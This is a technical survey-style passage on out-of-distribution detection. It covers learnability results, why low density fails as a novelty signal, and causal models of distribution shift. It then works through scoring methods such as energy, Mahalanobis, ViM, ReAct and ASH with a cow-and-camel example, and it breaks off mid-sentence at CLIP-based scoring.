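Someone who knew that R was coming could flag every point on the diagonal and catch all of R with almost no false alarms. Knowing that Q was coming would help much less. Every point from Q also occurs in training, half as often as it does under Q, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of Q when it judges one point at a time. Q is easy to detect in a batch, because 20 pairs in a row with matching signs would occur about once in a million times under the original distribution.

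Any detector that judges one input at a time therefore gets better at detecting some shifts by getting worse at detecting others. A designer who chooses one makes an assumption, even if unstated, about which shifts will occur.

### When detection can be learned

Learning theory asks how much has to be assumed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define a domain as a distribution of familiar inputs together with a distribution of OOD inputs. The algorithm trains on n familiar examples and never sees an OOD one. It then picks a rule h, which either assigns an input to a known class or flags it, from a set of available rules H. The risk of a rule, its average loss, is

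R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where α is the share of OOD inputs in use, and R_in and R_out are the risks on familiar and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best rule in H as n grows, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every domain in the collection:

E[R(h_n)] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

Here h_n is the rule the algorithm picks after n examples, and inf is the lowest value that rules in H can reach or approach.

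Since α is unknown, learnability requires what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

inf R(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

H must contain rules that get as close as possible to the lowest risk on familiar inputs and on OOD inputs at the same time.

The condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose 10% of cow photographs and 10% of goat photographs are identical silhouettes at dusk. A rule that accepts everything that could be a cow has zero risk on cows, and a rule that flags everything has zero risk on goats, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule handles both the cow silhouettes and the goat silhouettes correctly. If goats make up 10% of inputs, accepting the silhouettes misclassifies 1% of all inputs and flagging them misclassifies 9%. If goats make up 90%, these figures are reversed. The training photographs are the same either way, so the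 algorithm can't use them to determine which choice is better.

They use such overlaps to prove that detection is not learnable in the collection of all domains for any H whose rules differ at all in what they flag. They also prove that detection is not learnable in domains without overlap if three conditions hold: every input is flagged by some rule in H, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept, and H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning in ordinary classification, but not here, because an input missing from the training data may be either a rare familiar one or an OOD one. For example, if none of the 500 camels is white, we can't tell from the photographs whether white camels are in-distribution. Fang and colleagues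 prove matching theorems for AUROC.

They also show that if the collection contains only finitely many distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule can be nearly the best on both the familiar inputs and every OOD distribution that might accompany them. For fully connected neural networks, and familiar and OOD inputs that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are about 10^7,398 possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels, so no training set comes close to covering them.

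Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability, as in ordinary learning theory, requires fixing in advance a number of examples that is enough for every domain. Non-uniform learnability lets that number depend on the domain, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule.

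A simple detector they analyze shows the difference. Suppose every OOD input lies farther than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest, so it never misses an OOD input. Its false alarms depend on how spread out the familiar inputs are. Suppose they form 10 equally common, tight clusters, and the detector has 100 training examples. The probability that a new familiar input falls in a cluster with no training examples is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. With 1,000 clusters, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Enough training examples will make false alarms rare for any given number of clusters, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every number of clusters. If the familiar region has a bounded size, the number of clusters is limited, so uniform learning becomes possible.

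| Assumption | If the number of examples can depend on the domain | If the number is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region is bounded |
| No overlap, and either density changes smoothly, within known limits | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region is bounded |
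| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The negative result in the first row is stronger than the one Fang and colleagues proved, because it holds with no restriction on the available rules. Garov and Chaudhuri also refute Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever some available rule makes no errors. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. The VC dimension is 1, but no finite sample of familiar numbers is guaranteed to reveal which number is excluded. They also show that if the only assumption is that familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, every learning algorithm has an expected error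 rate of at least about α(1 − α) in some domain, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this minimum is about 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

The positive results all depend on a gap, smoothness or a known shape. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have such properties. The desert farm lacks them. Cows on sand also make up 2.5% of the training photographs, so the farm's photographs overlap with familiar inputs, and every row of the table assumes no overlap. A rule that flags every cow on sand would catch every photograph from the farm with only 2.5% false alarms, but someone has to know to flag that combination.

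### Why low density does not mean novelty

A natural way to avoid choosing is to flag inputs that were improbable in training. For continuous inputs, this usually means fitting a probability density model and flagging inputs with low density.

A density test can fail in high dimensions because the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a 32-by-32 color image, is densest at its center. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, recall that nearly all samples from such a distribution lie at a distance of about √D from the center, where D is the number of dimensions. That distance is about 55 here, and fewer than one sample in a trillion comes within 50. Yet the density at the center is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample. If zero stood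 for mid-gray, a density test would rate a blank gray image as the most familiar possible, although the distribution would never produce one.

Some researchers therefore flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. They accept only the typical set, where the log-density is close to its average. Zhang and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a run of 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set excludes the run of 100 heads, but swapping it for one of the 75-head sequences in the set would give a set of the same size with a higher total probability. A test based on the typical set also fails on Q and R because it uses only the density.

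By 2019 researchers had found that image models could rank out-of-distribution images as more probable than familiar ones. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of the CIFAR-10 dataset gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fitted models, and show how small these errors can be. Suppose a million familiar images are equally probable, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 other images. Each of the 10,000 then has a probability of one in a million, compared with 0.99 in a million for each familiar image, although the model generates familiar images 99% of the time.

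The density of a PixelCNN++ model trained on pictures of clothing separated them from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.097, far worse than guessing. Training the model to also lower the density it assigned to digits raised the AUROC to 1.000, with little loss of fit to the clothing. The model could make the distinction, but only after it was trained on the digits it had to exclude.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect density model would not solve the problem, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. If f is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

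p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose brightness x, between 0 and 1, has density 2x, so dark pictures are rare, with a density of 0.2 at x = 0.1 compared with 1.8 at x = 0.9. If the camera stores x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), which is 6.7 for the dark picture and 0.74 for the bright one. The pictures are the same, but the bright one now counts as more unusual under the test. Storing x² would give every picture a density of 1.

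Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. This answers the objection for inputs that could never have occurred in training, if the model correctly assigns them zero density. It does not help with inputs that are rare but possible, which include most inputs that break a correlation.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, identify a quantity that does not depend on coordinates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

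p(x|OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Density detectors use only the denominator.

In their example, familiar inputs come from N(0,1), a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2,1). The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density is e^(2x − 2). This ratio is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2, but the familiar density is 0.054 at both points. A density test therefore gives both points the same score, although x = 2 is strong evidence of an OOD input and x = −2 is strong evidence against one. Ranking inputs by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, while ranking them by the true density of the familiar inputs gives 0.86.

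Li and colleagues point out that a worse density model can therefore be a better detector. A model wrongly centered on −2 ranks nearly all inputs from low to high, and its AUROC also rounds to 0.92. The error helps only because it shifts the model's center away from the OOD inputs. If those inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.14, while the correct model would still have 0.86.

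Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that the ratio is a principled method, not just a repair for density tests. Its numerator still requires a description of the OOD inputs or a stand-in for one. Cows on sand and camels on grass each make up 2.5% of the training photographs. If the OOD inputs come from a desert farm with only cows, the ratio is 1/0.025 = 40 for a cow on sand and zero for a camel on grass. If they come from a green farm with only camels, the two values are swapped.

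### One table, two causal models

Knowing which alternatives are plausible often requires knowing what causes what, and correlations alone don't determine that. Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy distinguishes three levels of question: what one observation indicates about another (seeing), what happens if someone intervenes (doing), and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (imagining).

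Suppose animals choose their ground: half are cows, and 95% of cows walk onto grass while 95% of camels walk onto sand. Now suppose instead that the ground comes first. Half the fields are grass and half are sand, and farmers keep cows on 95% of the grass fields and camels on 95% of the sandy ones. Photographs from the two worlds have the same table of correlations, but spreading sand over every field has different results:

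| | Animals choose their ground | Ground determines the animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Share of cows where an observer finds sand | 5% | 5% |
| Share of cows after someone spreads sand everywhere | 50% | 5% |

Pearl writes the two quantities in the last rows as P(cow | sand) and P(cow | do(sand)). To compute the effect of an intervention, we remove the factor that normally determines the changed variable and keep the others. In the first world, the table factors into P(animal) × P(ground | animal). Spreading sand removes P(ground | animal) and leaves P(animal), so P(cow | do(sand)) is 50%. In the second world, the table factors into P(ground) × P(animal | ground). Spreading sand removes P(ground) and leaves P(animal | ground), so P(cow | do(sand)) is 5%.

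After the sand arrives, the rule "sand means camel" is right half the time in the first world and 95% of the time in the second. A model trained on any number of photographs from the table receives the same data in both worlds, so that data cannot be used to predict which accuracy the rule will have. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost all causal models, even unlimited observational data is not enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions.

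Pearl has concluded that deep-learning systems trained only on observations, without a causal model, will never be able to answer questions about interventions. Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, replies that words about causes are observable even if causes are not. A language model can learn from text how people answer causal questions, including what happens to a cow when its field is covered in sand. The theorem does not rule this out, because the text contains the results of other people's interventions and reasoning. Tiehen thinks such a model could pass Pearl's test without understanding causes. The reply also does not guarantee correct answers about interventions that nobody has described.

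### What adapting to shifts requires

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after interventions. They measure performance by regret, δ, the gap between the system's expected payoff and the best possible payoff. Their causal model is a causal Bayesian network, a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes.

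Their main theorem is that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, the whole causal network upstream of the payoff, both arrows and probabilities, can be worked out from its decisions. If the agent has a small positive regret δ, its decisions reveal only an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal network is enough to find good decisions after any such shift.

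The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent must bet on "cow" or "camel" without seeing the photograph. With probability q someone spreads sand everywhere, and otherwise someone replaces every animal with a cow. If c is P(cow | do(sand)), the chance of a cow is 1 − q(1 − c). A perfect agent switches to "camel" when this falls below one half, which happens at q = 1/(2(1 − c)). If the ground determines the animals, c is 0.05 and the agent switches at q = 0.53. If the animals choose their ground, c is 0.5 and "cow" is never the worse bet. Someone who sees only the bets can therefore calculate c, which the table of correlations left undetermined. If the agent earns 1 point for a correct bet and may have a regret of up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere from q = 0.50 to 0.55 in the first case, which puts c between 0 and about 0.10.

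Several assumptions limit the theorem:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Classification meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- At least one shift must change the best decision.
- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions, which change one variable without reference to the others, on every variable in the environment.
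- The agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt note that this makes its task easier, so the conclusion also applies to agents that do as well without being told.
- A negligible set of finely tuned environments is excluded. In one, a variable changes only the spread of the payoff and never its average, so no decision depends on it.

The most restrictive requirement is robustness to every local intervention. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that copes with new backgrounds but not with new cameras, though Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge could still be recovered from it. The theorem shows only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. It does not specify how the agent stores that knowledge, or show that training will produce an agent this robust. If the training data do not determine the direction of an arrow,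 as in the table of animals and backgrounds, no algorithm can learn from those data alone to handle all the shifts.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect the environment. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved a related result, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which others can extract from its behavior. Another version of that paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an optimal agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned how its environment changes.

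*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extracted model is less accurate if the agent acts at random, because the agent can mix its actions without ever learning which is best. But how the environment's states change can't be inferred from the agent's behavior if every state looks the same to the agent, because the best behavior then doesn't depend on those changes.

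### Noticing a break and predicting after it

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about making correct decisions after a shift that the agent knows about, while the detection theorems are about noticing that a shift has occurred. An agent can have either ability without the other.

On the desert farm, for example, a detector that uses only backgrounds can show that sand has replaced the grass but not whether the background rule still works. Similarly, a detector can correctly flag a goat without being able to identify it. Conversely, a classifier that uses only shape can label cows correctly on any ground but does not detect that the ground has changed.

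Yamin and colleagues show when an agent must detect a shift it isn't told about. For example, a robot might herd animals to identical gates on two farms, where humped animals belong in the left pen on one farm and the right pen on the other. If the robot's memory is the same on both farms when it reaches the gate, it will behave the same way and be wrong on one of them. If it does nearly as well as possible on both farms, its memory must therefore differ between them.

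Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much the agent's memories must differ between the two farms. Let ρ be the lowest probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the gate, g the value lost by choosing wrongly there, and ε the most that the agent falls short of the best possible value on either farm. Without discounting for delay, the total variation distance between the memories is at least 1 − 2ε/(ρg). If the robot always reaches the gate and ε is a tenth of g, the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who thought both farms equally likely could then identify the farm from the robot's memory at least 90% of the time.

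Registering a difference here means only having a signal of it, and the theorem guarantees this only where the difference affects what the agent should do. Two farms that differ in ways irrelevant to the agent's goals may leave identical memories. If nothing the robot meets before the gate differs between the farms, its memory can't differ either, and no robot can do well on both. For the same reason, a system that sees only photographs can't detect the registrar's new filing rule.

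If there is evidence, a system that already has candidate causal models can use it both to detect the break and to correct its predictions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks its uncertainty about both the current state and which shift has occurred. Suppose such a system knows that someone has spread sand everywhere and considers the two causal models equally likely. If it can recognize animals by shape, each cow it sees is 10 times as likely under "animals choose their ground" as under the other model (50% against 5%), while each camel is 1.9 times as likely under the other model. After two cows, the odds are 100 to 1 for "animals choose their ground", and the system can stop relying on the background. If neither model were right, the same calculation could still produce strong odds for one of them.

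Most classifiers have no such list of alternatives, and their designers often want predictions that stay the same when the setting changes. Li and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with using the same predictions to detect a change. A classifier that ignored backgrounds completely would label every cow on the desert farm correctly, and nobody could tell from its output that the grass was gone.

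## How detectors score a single input

An image classifier computes its answer in stages, and a detector's assumptions about strange inputs depend largely on which stage it uses. First an encoder turns the photograph into features, often hundreds or thousands of numbers. A final layer then combines the features into one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

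p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

Most detectors are post hoc, which means that engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

Suppose a classifier has the classes cow, camel and horse. A clear photograph of a cow gets the logits (9, 2, 1), and a photograph of a goat gets (4, −3, −4).

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives to its most probable class. A low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The probabilities can be misleading if taken at face value.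 When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because digits usually got even higher probabilities.

The score fails on the goat photograph because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each of the goat's logits is 5 lower than the corresponding logit for the cow, so both photographs get a top probability of 0.999.

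Scoring inputs by their top probability can also flag familiar ones. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier with many similar classes may split its probability among them. If two of the classes were breeds of cattle, a clear photograph of one might get the logits (9, 8.9, 1) and a top probability of only 52%. The paper proposes using the maximum logit instead. The maximum logit is 9 for both this photograph and the original cow, and 4 for the goat.

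Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into an energy. Detectors usually use the negative energy, which is higher for familiar inputs:

S(x) = log Σ_k e^(f_k)

This is about 9.0 for the cow and 4.0 for the goat. In a real pair from their paper, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus S. Familiar inputs tend to have higher values of both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence that an input is familiar.

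The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so a correctly labeled cow has the same loss with logits (9, 2, 1) as with (4, −3, −4). Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but the loss does not directly require this. Trained networks tend to give familiar inputs higher logits, though a particular goat may be an exception.

The energy and the maximum logit differ most when many logits are moderately high. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives every class a logit of 3, the maximum is only 3 but S is 9.9, higher than for the cow. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD inputs often have flatter logits. Its score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the others. LogitGap is zero for the flat input but 7.5 for both the cow and the goat, so, like softmax,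 it can't distinguish those two.

A strange input whose logits are exactly (9, 2, 1) escapes all of these scores.

### From a score to a decision

Engineers usually set the threshold from familiar data alone. They might score 1,000 ordinary photographs that the classifier did not train on and choose the threshold that accepts 950 of them. If that puts the threshold for S at 6, the detector accepts the cow and flags the goat. Using new photographs matters because training data can score as unusually familiar. In a nearest-neighbor detector, for example, each training photograph is its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero.

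This procedure sets the false-alarm rate but does not limit how many strange inputs the detector misses. With 1,000 photographs, sampling error typically leaves the true false-alarm rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. If the farm's camera starts running at night, the rate can rise well above that. Some detectors also have settings that are hard to choose without OOD examples. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made this criticism of ODIN, an early method that slightly alters the input and rescales the logits.

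When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, move to a safe state or ask a person. Abstaining is easier for a program that sorts photographs, which can set a photograph aside until someone looks at it, than for a self-driving car, which has to keep driving safely until a person takes over.

A system can also learn from the inputs it flags. Lee and colleagues add a class to their detector by averaging the features of its examples and updating one matrix, without retraining the network. A system that did this with flagged goats would register the violation by changing as well as by acting, but someone would first have to label the goats.

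### Distances between features

Lee and colleagues' own detector uses the features. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud around the class's average features, μ_c, and assumes that all the clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within a class. If h is the input's feature vector, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

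The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which members of a class vary little. A deviation of 4 adds 4 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 64 if it is 0.5.

This score can detect a broken correlation if the features represent the animal and its background separately. Suppose that, for the original 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, one feature represents the animal's shape and another is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among cows, the ground feature has an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19. A cow of typical shape then scores 0.05 on grass and 19 on sand, provided shape varies so little within each class that "cow" remains the nearest class.

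Cows on sand and camels on grass together make up 5% of the training photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs could reject both groups entirely and accept every photograph with a common pairing. The false-alarm rate would then be 5% overall but 100% for the groups in which the correlation fails. These rejections count as errors by the usual convention, although they would be useful warnings on the desert farm.

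The Gaussian assumption is often wrong. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce softmax probabilities, but a softmax classifier's features can have many other distributions. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths of feature vectors in several strong image models varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts. Long vectors got high OOD scores whether or not the input was familiar. Images with little variation, such as plain black ones, often had short vectors, so the detector missed them.

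To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The detector then ignores length, so it misses inputs whose feature vectors are unusual only in length.

Müller and Hein also describe the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. This approximates the ratio of densities from the previous section, using the single Gaussian in place of the unknown distribution of OOD inputs.

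Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption. They also divide each feature vector by its length, and then measure the distance from the new input's vector z to its k-th nearest neighbor z₍ₖ₎ in the training data:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The method still relies on OOD inputs lying far from familiar ones in feature space, and whether they do depends on what the encoder has learned to represent. If cows are familiar and the encoder gives a goat the same features as a cow, the goat's distance from the familiar inputs is near zero.

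The choice of k can decide whether a rare pairing counts as familiar. Suppose the 25 training photographs of cows on sand form a tight cluster. With k = 10, a new photograph of a cow on sand looks familiar because its tenth-nearest neighbor is inside the cluster. With k = 50, it looks unfamiliar because its fiftieth-nearest neighbor is outside the cluster. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class.

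The best distance to use depends on the network. In some trained classifiers, the features of each class shrink toward their average, and the averages line up with the weights of the final layer, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that scores based on class averages and boundaries become more competitive as collapse gets stronger. When collapse is weak, scores that measure what a simplified version of the features leaves out tend to do better.

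### What the logits leave out

A strange input can have familiar logits because the final layer discards information. If that layer turns 2,048 features into three logits, the features can change in at least 2,045 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that used this to alter images so drastically that they looked like nothing in the training data, while the classifier stayed confident.

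ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses the features and the logits together:

1. It finds the principal space, which consists of the directions in which training features vary most. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep 1,000 directions for networks with 2,048 or more features.
2. It measures the residual r, the length of the part of the input's feature vector that lies outside this space.
3. It multiplies r by a constant α, the average top logit in training divided by the average residual. The result is a "virtual logit" on the same scale as the real ones.
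4. It adds the virtual logit to the softmax as if it were another class. The probability of this extra class is the OOD score:

ViM(x) = e^(αr) / (e^(αr) + Σ_k e^(f_k))

Suppose the average top logit is 9 and the average residual is 3, so α is 3. A second goat has the same logits as the cow but a larger residual:

| | Cow | First goat | Second goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (9, 2, 1) | (4, −3, −4) | (9, 2, 1) |
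| Residual | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Maximum logit | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Negative energy | 9.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| LogitGap | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| ViM (higher is stranger) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

ViM gives the first goat a high score because its logits are low, and the second because of its residual.

The residual does not help detect a cow on sand. The principal space contains every sum of its directions, so if it includes the directions for cow shapes and sandy ground, it also includes their combination. The features can then have a residual of zero even if no training photograph paired the two. Mahalanobis distance can detect the pairing in the earlier example because it compares the ground with what is usual for cows.

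### Clipping and pruning

Activation shaping changes the features before the final layer computes the logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that OOD images often cause very high values in a few features, which can inflate a logit. ReAct replaces every feature value above a limit c with c. Sun, Guo and Li usually set c so that 90% of the values from familiar images fall below it. For one ImageNet network, this gave a limit of 1.0.

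Suppose the logit for "cow" is the sum of ten features. A real cow has five features at 1.0 and five at 0.8, and a strange input has one at 7.0, four at 0.3 and five at 0.16. Both logits are 9.0. Clipping each feature at 1.0 leaves the cow's logit at 9.0 but lowers the strange input's to 3.0, a difference that any score based on the logits can detect. If the strange input had activated the ten features as evenly as the cow did, clipping would not have changed its logit.

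Clipping can also remove useful information. In Sun and colleagues' test, it reduced classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this loss by clipping only for detection and classifying accepted inputs with the original features.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic et al., 2022) introduces ASH, which removes most of an input's features, often 90%, by setting the lowest values to zero. One variant leaves the remaining features unchanged, and another replaces them with a single constant. A third, ASH-S, multiplies them by e^(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the features before pruning and s₂ is the sum afterwards. The detector then usually computes the energy score from the resulting logits. ASH reshapes the features without using statistics from the training data, though the detector still needs familiar data to set its threshold.

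If ASH-S removes the lower half of the ten features, the cow's sum falls from 9.0 to 5.0, and the multiplier e^1.8 raises it to 30.2. The strange input's sum falls only to 8.2, and its smaller multiplier raises it to 24.6. Without the multiplier, the strange input would look more familiar than the cow.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that ReAct and ASH each apply one fixed rule to every class and network. The pattern such a rule relies on may not hold in a new network. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) say that many detectors perform poorly when moved between architectures, and propose rescaling the logits as a more portable method.

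### Disagreement and learned confidence

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from several networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. A common measure of disagreement is

I = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s

Each p is one network's list of class probabilities. H is entropy, the average surprisal of an answer drawn from those probabilities.

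If one network gives "cow" 99.9% and another gives "camel" 99.9%, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only 0.01 bits, so I, the difference, is 0.99 bits. If both networks give each class 50%, the average is the same, but I is zero. The measure separates disagreement between networks from ambiguity that makes every network's prediction uncertain, such as a silhouette at dusk. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network many times with different parts switched off at random.

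Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Ten networks trained on the 1,000 photographs may all learn that sand means camel, and would then confidently misidentify the cow on the desert farm. The photographs contain no cows on sand, and starting each network from different weights doesn't change that. The networks could disagree about the cow if they relied on different features, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do.

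A network can also have an extra output trained to estimate the network's confidence. Some methods train this output using the network's mistakes on familiar data, on the assumption that OOD inputs resemble familiar inputs that are hard to classify. The second goat in the table may not resemble those inputs, since its logits match those of a cow that is easy to classify.

### Training with outliers

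If engineers can collect examples of strange inputs, they can train the classifier to be unsure about them. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)]

The first term is the average loss for the correct class y on familiar inputs. The second, weighted by λ, is an average over outliers and is lowest when all K classes are equally probable. For the first goat, with logits (4, −3, −4), the second term is 5.0, compared with a minimum of log 3, or 1.1. Training therefore makes the goat's class probabilities more equal, and the maximum softmax probability can then detect similar goats.

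Liu and colleagues instead train the classifier to separate the energies. In terms of S, their added loss is

L_energy = E_in[max(0, a − S(x))²] + E_out[max(0, S(x) − b)²]

This loss penalizes familiar inputs with S below a and outliers with S above b. With a = 8 and b = 5, the cow and the first goat have no penalty, while the second goat, whose S is 9.0, has a penalty of 16. The loss affects the overall level of the logits, which the usual loss does not constrain.

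Both methods assume that future OOD inputs will resemble the outliers used in training. Liu and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after removing images that also appear in the familiar datasets. A collection chosen to exclude known classes would contain no cows on sand. Adding them would teach the classifier to be unsure about an animal it should recognize.

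*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys other methods that make their own outliers. VOS samples them from improbable regions of the feature space, and SSOD takes them from the backgrounds of familiar images. For the cow classifier, SSOD's outliers would include grass and sand with no animal. Training the classifier to have low confidence on these could make it less likely to answer "cow" based on grass alone.

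### Likelihood and reconstruction

Generative models learn to produce images like those in the training data, and some also assign each image a probability density p(x). The simplest generative detector flags images with low density, measured as high −log p(x). This often fails, for the reasons given in the previous section. One later method in Lu and colleagues' survey handles strange images that have high density but lie in a region with almost no total probability. It estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's images can vary near that point, and accepts an image only if the region around it holds a non-negligible share of the probability.

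Reconstruction detectors compare an image x with a version g(x) that the model rebuilds from partial information, for example by computing ‖x − g(x)‖². An autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers and expands it again. It should rebuild familiar images better because it learned to compress only those. An autoencoder trained on cows may copy a goat just as accurately if the list is too long, and will blur both animals if the list is too short.

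Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, make this trade-off adjustable. The detector adds noise to an image and has the model restore it. With a little noise, the goat stays visible and the model restores it almost unchanged, but heavy noise can cause the model to alter a familiar cow too. Lu and colleagues describe a method by Graham and others that combines several kinds of reconstruction error instead of relying on one.

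MoodCat, another method in the survey, hides part of the image and fills it in according to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels a cow on sand "camel", the filled-in part should look like a camel and differ from the original, whereas if the label is "cow", it should match. A detector like this could therefore flag the cow on sand only when the classifier mislabels it, provided the model that fills in the image follows the label and is not itself misled by the background.

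### Comparing images with text

CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so a user can classify images by listing class names. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the image and each description, such as "a photo of a cow", and applies softmax. The score, called maximum concept matching, is the highest resulting probability:

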